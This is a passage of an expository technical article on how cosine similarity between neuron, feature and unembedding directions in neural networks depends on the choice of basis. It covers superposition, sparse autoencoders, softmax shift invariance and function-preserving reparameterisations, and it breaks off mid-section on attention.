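# Choosing a basis and a similarity measure for neuron and feature directions in neural networks

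## Neurons, directions and cosine similarity

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and produces another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its output, treat a list of 768 numbers as a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a property of the input (being in French, say) as a direction in that space. To compare two properties, they usually compute the cosine similarity of their directions, which is the cosine of the angle between them. This is easy to compute and report, but it is less clear whether it reveals anything about what the network does, because the angle can change with the coordinates used to describe the directions.

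### Activation vectors, neurons and features

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. A basis is a set of directions that can be scaled and added to produce any activation vector in exactly one way. The simplest basis has one direction per entry, so for vectors with two entries it is (1, 0) and (0, 1). A tilted pair of axes describes the same vectors just as well.

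In some layers the choice of axes matters to the computation, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. One such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it gives different results along tilted axes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a set of axes like this a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for its directions. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. Word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, have no privileged basis, because one can rewrite them in new coordinates, undo the change in the weights that follow, and get the same outputs.

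"Feature" is harder to define. Roughly, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Elhage and colleagues consider three more precise definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would include mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, a property that humans understand, is too narrow because a network that predicts protein structures may rely on chemistry nobody has yet recognised. They lean towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but admit that it is slightly circular. Because the term is loose, studies can use the same name for different features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two studies of "gender", one about changing "king" to "queen" and the other about gender bias in sentences about a nurse.

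On the view that features are directions, each feature *i* has a direction *W*ᵢ, and the activation vector is the sum *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …, where *x*ᵢ is how strongly feature *i* is present. The best-known evidence is word arithmetic, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Word arithmetic does not work consistently, however. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

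### When one neuron responds to several things

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A popular explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than there are dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be orthogonal (at right angles to each other). Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in toy networks. Wherever it occurs, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature.

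The converse does not hold, though. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, one along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features. But there are only two features for two dimensions, and their directions are orthogonal, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis.

Bricken and colleagues give an even smaller example, with one neuron that can only be on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together, and each has a different correct next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model assigns all its probability to the correct word a quarter of the time and otherwise splits it equally among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two words, and the loss is ln 2,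 or about 0.69. Training favours the neuron that fires on both features because its loss is lower.

Several features can also end up on one neuron by chance, even in a network wide enough to give every feature its own orthogonal direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on how this can happen. Random starting weights can put the features on the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can keep them there.

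Some neurons that seem to mix concepts may instead be responding to a shared word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) points out that a neuron that fires for both "lender" and "riverside" could be tracking the word "bank". The paper compared pairs using the same word with different meanings to pairs using different words with the same meaning. The shared word consistently produced more overlap, in models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. To demonstrate superposition, a researcher has to show that more features can be recovered from a layer than it has dimensions, which a list of neuron labels cannot do.

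### Transformers, sparse autoencoders and ablation

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through many blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer, which contains neurons and works on each token separately. Each possible next token has a vector called its unembedding, and the token's score is the dot product of its unembedding with the final activation.

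The residual stream is the vector passed between the blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. No nonlinear function acts on the stream's coordinates one by one, so in theory it has no privileged basis. In practice, its coordinates differ from random directions. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately.

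If neurons are not the right units, researchers can look for better ones with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues write the approximation as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where *x* is the activation vector, *b* a constant vector, *f*ᵢ(*x*) the strength of feature *i*, and *d*ᵢ its decoder direction, the vector that this feature adds to the rebuilt activation. For a layer of 512 neurons they trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. The entries need not look like neurons: in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports almost no resemblance in meaning between SAE features and their best-matching neurons.

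Ablation means removing one component's contribution and measuring what changes. For example, in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) subtract one SAE feature's contribution to an MLP layer's output, recompute the residual stream, and record how much a second feature changes, in units of that feature's own standard deviation. Ablation intervenes on a running network, whereas the cosine between decoder directions is computed from the weights alone.

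### The cosine is a sum with signs

The dot product of two vectors *a* and *b* multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of the two vectors:

$$a \cdot b = \sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i b_i, \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{a_i b_i}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two nonzero vectors *a* and *b* is their dot product *a*·*b* divided by the product of their lengths, where the length ‖*a*‖ is the square root of *a*·*a*. It lies between −1 (opposite directions) and 1 (the same direction), and doubling either vector leaves it unchanged. The dot product is a sum of products of matching coordinates, and dividing by the lengths, which are positive, rescales each term without changing its sign. Positive terms can therefore cancel negative ones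 in both the dot product and the cosine similarity.

Take *a* = (1, 1) and *b* = (1, −1), with one coordinate per neuron. The dot product is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0. Each vector has length √2, so the cosine is ½ − ½, also 0. Yet the two vectors use the same two neurons, and use them equally strongly. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have cosine 0 too, and they share no neuron at all. To tell these pairs apart, one can drop the signs:

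$$\text{overlap}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i |a_i|\,|b_i|}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

This overlap is 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

The right measure depends on the question. If (1, 1) is an activation vector and (1, −1) holds the weights of a neuron in the next layer, that neuron's input is the dot product, so the two terms cancel inside the network and the input is zero. If the two vectors are instead feature directions, ablating the first neuron would disturb both features, and only the overlap gives any indication of this.

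The overlap, however, depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the first pair into (√2, 0) and (0, √2), up to signs. The cosine is still 0, but the overlap drops from 1 to 0. The overlap therefore makes sense only where there is some reason to care about these particular axes. Rotation doesn't change the cosine, but some other changes of coordinates do. For example, doubling the first coordinate of the original pair gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine is 0.6.

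### What counts as a high cosine

A cosine of 0.2 can be far above chance in a space of many dimensions, because random directions there are almost always nearly orthogonal. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give a short derivation of the standard deviation of the cosine. If we rotate the axes so that one of the two directions lies along the first axis, its cosine with a random unit vector *x* is the first coordinate, *x*₁. The squares of all *d* coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so the average of *x*₁² is 1/*d*. The average of *x*₁ is 0, since *x* and −*x* are equally likely, so the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√*d*.

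For *d* = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, the standard deviation is 0.036. A cosine of 0.2 is about five and a half standard deviations from zero, and fewer than one random pair in ten million would have a cosine that far from zero. The same geometry allows superposition. A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* exactly orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal ones grows exponentially with *n*.

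Papers on steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output, now routinely use this baseline. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives the standard deviation as 0.016 to 0.020 for models between 2,560 and 4,096 dimensions wide. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) counts a cosine as above the baseline if it exceeds 2/√*d*. This threshold is fairly low, since about one random pair in forty would exceed it.

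The baseline assumes a pair chosen in advance. Searching a whole dictionary for its closest pair raises the cosine to expect by chance. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) showed in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* that among *n* random directions in *d* dimensions, the square of the largest cosine is approximately (4 ln *n* − ln ln *n*)/*d*, with a random term of order 1/*d*. For 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions, which form about 300 million pairs, the largest cosine is typically a little above 0.2, a value that would be very surprising for a single pair chosen in advance.

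It also assumes that the vectors are spread evenly in all directions, and real activation vectors often are not. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) measured the similarity of activations across 20 emotionally neutral factual sentences. The baseline cosine in Google's Gemma-3 was 0.988, so two activation vectors with a cosine of 0.95 would be unusually far apart in that model. Random directions can also mislead when used as experimental controls. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) examines attempts to suppress personal information through SAE features. It warns that a uniformly random direction may point away from the region where activations lie, and may disrupt the model for that reason alone. It adds a control that draws 20 other decoder directions from the same SAE.

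Probably the most useful reference point for a cosine between two directions is the cosine one direction has with itself when it is measured again on fresh data. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) measured this for emotion directions in a speech model, comparing directions computed from one half of ten speakers with directions computed from the other half. Anger had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise. Happiness had 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. Sadness had a cosine with itself that was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the closest other emotion. A cosine of about 0.60 therefore barely distinguishes anger or happiness from surprise in this model, even though it is far higher than random directions would give. When both directions were computed from all ten speakers, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions was due to the shared voices.

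### Three readings of a cosine

If two feature directions have a high cosine by any of these standards, a researcher might conclude that the features have similar meanings, are active on the same inputs, or have similar effects on the output, but these are three different claims.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) adopts the first reading without qualification, holding that decoder cosine "directly measures semantic redundancy". It argues that the decoder is the better guide to meaning because the encoder, the half of an SAE that determines which features are active, has directions shaped mainly by the demand for sparsity. This is a reason to prefer decoder directions to encoder directions, but showing that closeness in either set tracks meaning requires evidence from outside the geometry, such as the texts on which each feature is active.

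The similarity of two features' decoder directions doesn't determine how often they are active on the same inputs. A feature for French text and a feature for German text might well have similar decoder directions and never be active on the same sentence. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) therefore measures both the cosine between decoder directions and the correlation between the features' activations over a body of text. This correlation is also a cosine, taken after subtracting each feature's average activation, but its vectors have one coordinate per token of text, while a decoder direction has one per dimension of the layer.

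Droste and colleagues take a high decoder cosine to show only that two features write in similar directions. It does not test whether one feature changes the other. Two directions can have opposite effects even when their cosine is very high. If two directions of length 1 have cosine 0.9, a later neuron whose weights (also of length 1) point along the difference between them receives +0.22 from one and −0.22 from the other. Directions with a low cosine can also have identical effects. The vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) have cosine −0.8, but if the output depends only on the first coordinate, swapping one for the other does not change the output.

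Lee and colleagues make a related distinction between forming a representation and using it. A probe, a simple function fitted to predict a feature from activations, can succeed on information that the rest of the network does not use. Only an intervention can show that the network uses it. Steering is one such intervention, and *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* reports, for each model, how the cosine between text and image directions correlates with the success of steering across the two modalities. The next nine cases test the three readings separately, since a cosine that predicts one of them may not predict the others.

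## Output-layer word vectors: the same predictions with a cosine of 1 or −1

A language model uses its unembeddings to score the tokens, then turns the scores into probabilities with a fixed formula, so the relation between the unembeddings and the predictions can be worked out exactly. Nielsen (2026) proves in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* that the cosine between two unembeddings gives no information about the model's probabilities. For any two different unembeddings in a model, there are two other models that give the same probabilities as the original on every input, one in which the cosine between those tokens' unembeddings is 1 and one in which it is −1.

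### A shift that changes no probability

The formula is the softmax. If *u*ᵢ is the unembedding of label *i* and *h* is the final activation, the probability of label *i* is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot h)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j \cdot h)}.$$

The labels can be the tokens of a language model or the classes of an image classifier. Now add one vector *v* to every unembedding. Every score changes by the same amount, *v*·*h*, so

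$$\frac{\exp((u_i + v) \cdot h)}{\sum_j \exp((u_j + v) \cdot h)} = \frac{\exp(v \cdot h)\,\exp(u_i \cdot h)}{\exp(v \cdot h)\,\sum_j \exp(u_j \cdot h)} = p_i.$$

The common factor cancels whatever *h* is. The angles between the unembeddings, however, do change, as Nielsen's example shows:

| Added to every unembedding | First label | Second label | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 0.8 |
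| (−0.75, −0.75) | (0.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) | −1 |
| (−1.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) | (−0.75, 0.75) | 1 |

For example, if *h* is (2, 0), the first label scores 2, 0.5 and −0.5 in the three versions and the second scores 1, −0.5 and −1.5, so the first label scores 1 higher in each version.

If the two unembeddings are plotted as points, their cosine depends on the angle between them as seen from the origin. Adding *v* to every point amounts to moving the origin. The cosine is −1 when the origin is halfway between the points and 1 when it is on the same line but beyond either point. Other positions give every value in between. The predictions stay the same wherever the origin is, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores, and moving the origin doesn't change *u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ.

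### Centring the unembeddings

The obvious repair is to fix the origin by subtracting the mean unembedding from each one. Two models that differ only by a shift then have the same vectors, and the cosine at least has a definite value. But Nielsen points out that it still doesn't tell us which labels can be likely on the same inputs. Four labels in two dimensions are enough to see the problem:

$$A = (3, 1), \quad B = (3, -1), \quad C = (4, 0), \quad D = (-10, 0).$$

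These sum to zero, so they are already centred. *A* and *B* have a cosine of 0.8. They have equal scores only when *h* has the form (*t*, 0), which gives 3*t* to *A* and *B*, 4*t* to *C* and −10*t* to *D*. *C* scores highest when *t* is positive and *D* when *t* is negative, so *A* and *B* can share first place only at *t* = 0, where all four labels tie. *A* and *D* have a cosine of −0.95, but *h* = (−1, 13) gives each of them a score of 10, compared with −16 for *B* and −4 for *C*. The model then gives *A* and *D* almost exactly half the probability each.

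If a long ruler, held at right angles to *h*, slides towards the four points from far away in the direction of *h*, the first point it touches is the label with the highest score. Two labels can share first place only if the ruler can lie against both points with all the others behind it, so the line between them has to be an edge of the shape that a rubber band would make around the points. *C* sticks out between *A* and *B*, so no edge joins them, but an edge does join *A* and *D*. The cosine of two labels doesn't take account of the other labels, which help determine this shape. Moving the origin can also change the cosine without changing the shape.

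Making all the unembeddings the same length doesn't solve the problem either. The six vectors (±1, 0) and (±0.96, ±0.28) all have length 1 and sum to zero. The vectors (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28) have a cosine of 0.84, but they can never tie for the highest score, because whenever their scores are equal, (1, 0) or (−1, 0) scores higher. However, (0.96, 0.28) and (−0.96, 0.28) tie for the highest score when *h* = (0, 1), even though their cosine is −0.84.

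If all label vectors have the same length, say 1, a label can still always tie for first place with its nearest neighbour. If *b* is the label with the highest cosine to *a*, then *h* = *a* + *b* gives both labels a score of 1 + *a*·*b*. Any other label *c* scores *c*·*a* + *c*·*b*, which is lower because *c*·*a* is at most *a*·*b* and *c*·*b* is less than 1. However, no cosine cutoff separates the pairs that can tie for first place from those that can't.

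### What all the cosines together determine

Nielsen and Grivas (2026), in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, show that whether the full table of cosines is more informative than a single cosine depends on the classifier.

A sigmoid classifier makes a separate decision about each label, so it can label one photograph both "dog" and "beach". Label *i* is present when *u*ᵢ·*h* is positive. The cosines between all pairs of unembeddings determine which combinations of labels are possible. The lengths don't matter, because they never change the sign of a score. The cosines fix the directions up to a rotation or reflection, which changes the *h* that produces a given combination but not which combinations are possible. For example, if three unit vectors all have a cosine of −0.5 with each other, their sum has squared length 3 − 3 = 0. Their scores must then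 add up to zero, so the classifier can never assign all three labels at once, although it can assign any two. The free shift doesn't work here, because adding *v*·*h* to every score changes the sigmoid probabilities.

Impossible combinations also occur in practice. In *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, Grivas, Vergari and Lopez study classifiers with thousands of labels and fewer input features than labels. They show that this makes exponentially many label combinations impossible, and find such combinations on three widely used datasets.

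For a softmax classifier, even the full table of cosines between label vectors does not determine which classes the model can rank first. Nielsen and Grivas present two models with the same cosines, one of which can never rank class 3 first. A similar pair can be built from the label vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The last label ranks first when *h* = (1, 1). Shrinking its vector to (0.25, 0.25) leaves every cosine unchanged but moves it inside the triangle formed by the other three, so no *h* can give it the largest dot product.

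The solution is to compare differences between unembeddings. Label *i* ranks above label *j* when (*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ)·*h* is positive, so a ranking is a pattern of signs, as in the sigmoid case, but with differences replacing the unembeddings. Nielsen and Grivas prove that the cosines between all these differences determine which rankings are possible. A shift doesn't change these cosines. However, the result is hard to use on a whole vocabulary, because 50,000 tokens have about 1.25 billion differences and nearly 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of differences. A ranking also counts as possible if any vector *h* would produce it, even if no real text leads the network to that *h*.

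### What training does with the shift

The translation theorem shows that equivalent models exist, but not that training produces them. It also applies only to unembeddings. Adding a vector *w* to every final activation would change label *i*'s score by *u*ᵢ·*w*, which generally differs between labels and so changes the probabilities. One could therefore object that the shift has little practical relevance and that the origin in a trained model is not arbitrary.

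Training with Adam shifts the unembeddings relative to the origin. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to *u*ᵢ, which is (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)*h*, where *y*ᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. The *p*ᵢ and the *y*ᵢ both sum to 1, so the gradients sum to zero. Stochastic gradient descent moves each vector by the same multiple of its gradient, so the mean unembedding stays where it started. Adam instead divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. The vectors of rare tokens then move further relative to their gradients, so the steps no longer cancel and the mean drifts away from the origin.

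They trained pairs of models, one with standard Adam and the other with a version that applies the same divisor to every token. In one pair, with 760 million parameters and 5 billion training tokens, the models reached test losses of 2.85 and 2.86. The mean vector was 63% as long as the average token vector with standard Adam and 1% as long with the modified version. If all the token vectors had equal length, the average cosine between two of them would be the square of that ratio, about 0.40 in the first model and practically 0 in the second. The correlation between the cosines and human ratings of word similarity was 0.14 with standard Adam and 0.55 with the modified version.

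The gap was smaller in larger models. For models with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens, the losses were 2.131 and 2.129, and the correlations were 0.54 and 0.67. The models in each pair trained separately and may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shift. Still, it shows that cosines can reflect word meaning much better in one model than in another that predicts text about equally well.

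The shift can change the predictions in some architectures. The models in these experiments use the same vector for a token's input and its unembedding, so adding *v* would also change the first layer's input. Google's Gemma 2 replaces each score *l* with *c* tanh(*l*/*c*), where *c* is 30 by default. A gap between scores of 0 and 1 then stays close to 1, but a gap between 30 and 31 shrinks to about 0.41, so adding 30 to both scores changes the probabilities.

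Even with an ordinary softmax, the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, subtract the mean unembedding after every training step. In theory this leaves the probabilities, loss and gradients unchanged, but it makes training more stable because computers round numbers. For example, if one label scores 128.5 and ten others score 128, the first should have a probability of 0.142, but rounding its score to 128 reduces this to 0.091.

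Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on models with 28 million parameters in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. The scores grew large under AdamW, a common variant of Adam, at every precision they tried. Training broke down when the output layer used 16-bit numbers but remained stable when it used 32-bit numbers.

### When similar predictions imply similar representations

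Two separately trained models almost never give exactly the same probabilities. How similar are their final-layer vectors if the probabilities are merely close?

For exact equality there is a known theorem, which Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, take as their starting point. Suppose two softmax models have the same number of dimensions and the same probabilities on every input, and suppose that the activations and the differences between unembeddings in one of them span the whole space. Then there is an invertible matrix *A* such that

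$$h(x) = A\,h'(x), \qquad u_i - u_j = A^{-\top}(u'_i - u'_j).$$

The cosines between differences determine the possible rankings, but *A* need not preserve angles, so these cosines can also vary between two models with identical predictions.

When two models' predictions are only close, whether their representations must be similar depends on how closeness is measured. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and tends to fall during ordinary training on a cross-entropy loss. Nielsen and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small KL divergence doesn't guarantee similar representations. They construct two models in which each label has its own cluster of activations, and rearrange the clusters in the second model together with their unembeddings. As the unembeddings grow longer, both models assign nearly all the probability to the same label, and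 the order of the remaining labels hardly affects the divergence.

As the length increased from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when one model's vectors are an exact linear function of the other's, never exceeded 0.001.

They found a similar rearrangement in trained networks. Two image classifiers with two-dimensional final layers had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but trucks lay between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other. Their representations had a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. Because the divergence between the two models was about 1.1, they show that models with nearly equal losses can have different representations, but not that models with nearly identical predictions can. In separate experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

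Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, get a guarantee by comparing the scores themselves. They centre the scores and define the distance *d* between two models as the root-mean-square length of the difference between their score vectors. They then prove that

$$\text{mean canonical correlation} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{d^2}{m\,\mu_m},$$

where *m* is the number of dimensions and *μ*ₘ is the *m*-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first model's scores. A small KL divergence also limits *d*², but only up to a factor of 4(ln *τ*)²/*τ*, where *τ* is a lower bound on every probability that either model assigns. With 50,000 tokens *τ* can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million and the guarantee is useless in practice.

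In their experiment with bird images, a teacher network learned to recognise 33 classes of bird along with attributes such as crest colour, and student networks then learned to imitate its outputs. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence identified the class with 93% accuracy, slightly better than the teacher's 91%. But a linear probe on their final activations identified the attribute only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teacher and about 3% for guessing. Students trained to match the teacher's scores identified the class with 92% accuracy, and the probe identified the attribute 75% of the time. Much of the attribute information was evidently in the scores of unlikely labels, which have little effect on the KL divergence.

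These guarantees cover only the final layer, and most of them require more labels than dimensions. Language models usually meet that condition, but the experiments used only synthetic data and images. There is no comparable theorem yet for which changes of representation in earlier layers preserve the predictions.

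## Hidden layers rewritten in new coordinates

No theorem lists every change that an earlier layer allows, but one family is easy to construct. Whenever a network multiplies an activation vector by a weight matrix, one can multiply the activation by an invertible matrix and the weights by its inverse. The two cancel, so every output stays the same, but the angles between activation vectors usually change. How much this affects cosine similarity depends on the part of the network, because most layers do more than multiply by a matrix.

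### A different inner product

Let *h* be an activation vector and *W* the weights that act on it next. For any invertible matrix *D*, replace *h* by *Dh* and *W* by *WD*⁻¹. Then

$$(WD^{-1})(Dh) = Wh,$$

so the rest of the network receives exactly the same numbers. This is a function-preserving change of coordinates. The dot product of two activation vectors *u* and *v*, however, becomes

$$(Du)\cdot(Dv) = u^\top D^\top D\,v = u^\top G\,v, \qquad G = D^\top D.$$

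An inner product is a rule that assigns a number to two vectors and thereby defines lengths and angles. The matrix *G* defines a new one, and the cosine in the new coordinates is

$$\cos_G(u,v) = \frac{(Du)\cdot(Dv)}{\lVert Du\rVert\,\lVert Dv\rVert}, \qquad \lVert Du\rVert^2 = u^\top G\,u.$$

The ordinary cosine is the case in which *G* is the identity matrix. Rotations and reflections satisfy *D*ᵀ*D* = *I*, so they leave every cosine as it was. A shear, which slides points sideways in proportion to their height, does not. Take

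$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. The shear turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A neuron in the next layer with weights (2, 3) receives 5 from the activation (1, 1). After the change of coordinates, the activation and the weights are both (2, 1), so the neuron still receives 5.

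For any two vectors that don't lie on one line, we can choose *D* to make the cosine between the transformed vectors any value strictly between −1 and 1. But every *D* preserves linear combinations, so if *u* = 2*v* + *w*, then *Du* = 2*Dv* + *Dw*.

### How far the cosines moved in two trained networks

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied such changes to trained networks. The first was a small two-layer network that recognised handwritten digits from the Digits dataset. Cain multiplied its hidden activations on the test images by an invertible matrix and put the inverse into the final classifier. Every prediction stayed the same, and no score changed by more than about 0.000015, which is rounding error. But the cosine between two images' activations changed by 0.133 on average.

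Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine, before and after, and compared the two lists by their Jaccard overlap, the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 0.72, which means that about 16% of the neighbours changed, not roughly 28% as Cain concludes. Two lists of ten that share *k* images contain 20 − *k* distinct images, so their overlap is *k*/(20 − *k*), which equals 0.72 when *k* is about 8.4.

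The second network classified CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 68% accuracy. In its second-to-last layer, the cosines changed by 0.050 on average, and the neighbour overlap was again 0.72. Cain then varied the condition number of *D*, the ratio of the most to the least that *D* stretches any vector. A rotation has a condition number of 1, and it left the cosines and neighbours unchanged. At a condition number of 20, the cosines changed by about 0.08 and the overlap fell to 0.63, or about 7.7 neighbours in ten. The nearest neighbour changed for 37% of the images.

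A condition number of 20 permits much larger changes than these. A matrix with condition number *κ* can turn a right angle into an angle with a cosine as high as (*κ*² − 1)/(*κ*² + 1), which is 0.995 for *κ* = 20. The average pair of images was evidently far from this worst case. Identical predictions follow from the algebra, so the only new information from the experiments is the size of the changes. That size depends on the matrices, and Cain gives no rule for choosing them. The results therefore show how different an equivalent network could look, but not how much two separately trained networks differ.

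### An earlier result from recommender systems

Training itself can leave the cosines undetermined. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied matrix factorisation, a method that streaming services and shops use to recommend items. A table *X* records which users chose which items. The model approximates it by *XAB*ᵀ, where the rows of *XA* are vectors for users and the rows of *B* are vectors for items, so that a user's score for an item is a dot product. Two common training objectives are

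$$\min_{A,B}\; \lVert X - XAB^\top \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert AB^\top \rVert^2,$$

$$\min_{A,B}\; \lVert X - XAB^\top \rVert^2 + \lambda \left( \lVert XA \rVert^2 + \lVert B \rVert^2 \right),$$

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

The first objective depends only on the product *AB*ᵀ, so multiplying the columns of *A* by any nonzero constants and dividing the corresponding columns of *B* by the same constants changes neither the objective nor any score. It does change the cosines between items. If the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of constants gives every two different items a cosine of 0. Another choice gives the users exactly the cosines they had in the raw data.

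The second objective penalises the two sets of vectors separately, which removes this freedom. For example, if two positive numbers must have a product of 4, the penalty selects 2 and 2, whose squares add up to 8, over 1 and 4, whose squares add up to 17. Only rotations remain free, and they don't change the cosines, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are also the most meaningful. They cite evidence that the first objective, which leaves the cosines arbitrary, predicts new data better.

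They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters. Different rescalings of the same solution produced very different similarities between items. One of their remedies is to compare users by their predicted scores, the rows of *XAB*ᵀ, which no rescaling affects.

### What each part of a network allows

Cain's change of coordinates works because the activations feed into a linear classifier. But if the layer that produces the activations ends in a ReLU, they are never negative, while *Dh* can have negative entries. The rewritten network may therefore need an extra linear step that the original architecture lacks.

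Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes pass through a nonlinear function *σ* without such a step. They require that a change *A* before the function have the same effect as some change *B* after it:

$$\sigma(Ah) = B\,\sigma(h).$$

If a hidden layer has no nonlinear function, any invertible matrix can be used to change its coordinates while preserving the network's outputs. With a sigmoid, one can only reorder the neurons. With ReLU, one can also multiply each neuron by a positive constant, because ReLU(3*x*) = 3 ReLU(*x*). *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* confirmed numerically that this rescaling preserves the outputs up to rounding error.

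The same paper (2026) adds a training penalty on the imbalance between each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. The penalty changes the lengths of these weight vectors but not their directions or the network's function.

Reordering coordinates doesn't change a cosine, but rescaling them does. Doubling one coordinate, which earlier raised the cosine of (1, 1) and (1, −1) from 0 to 0.6, can be done in a ReLU layer without changing any output. Rescaling doesn't change which neurons a direction uses or the signs of the terms in the dot product, so it shifts only the balance between positive and negative terms. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) reports that GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, allows only reordering.

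Many recent language models use gated layers, which multiply each neuron's nonlinear output by a second, linear signal. *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) shows that the output weights can't undo a rotation of these neurons. They can undo a rescaling, because doubling a neuron's linear signal and halving its output weights leaves the layer's output unchanged.

Godfrey and colleagues tested their analysis on a five-layer image classifier. They applied either a random allowed change or a random rotation to one layer, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 passes through the data. The network lost much less accuracy after the allowed changes than after the rotations. In a larger image network, rotating the axes also made fewer of them interpretable, but rotation did not have this effect in two networks that had no nonlinear function where the axes were rotated.

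In an attention layer, each token has a query vector *q* and a key vector *k*, and the dot product *q*·*k* determines how much one token draws on another. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix *Λ* and all keys by the transpose of its inverse preserves every such score:

$$(\Lambda q)\cdot(\Lambda^{-\top}k) = q^\top \Lambda^\top \Lambda^{-\top} k = q\cdot k.$$

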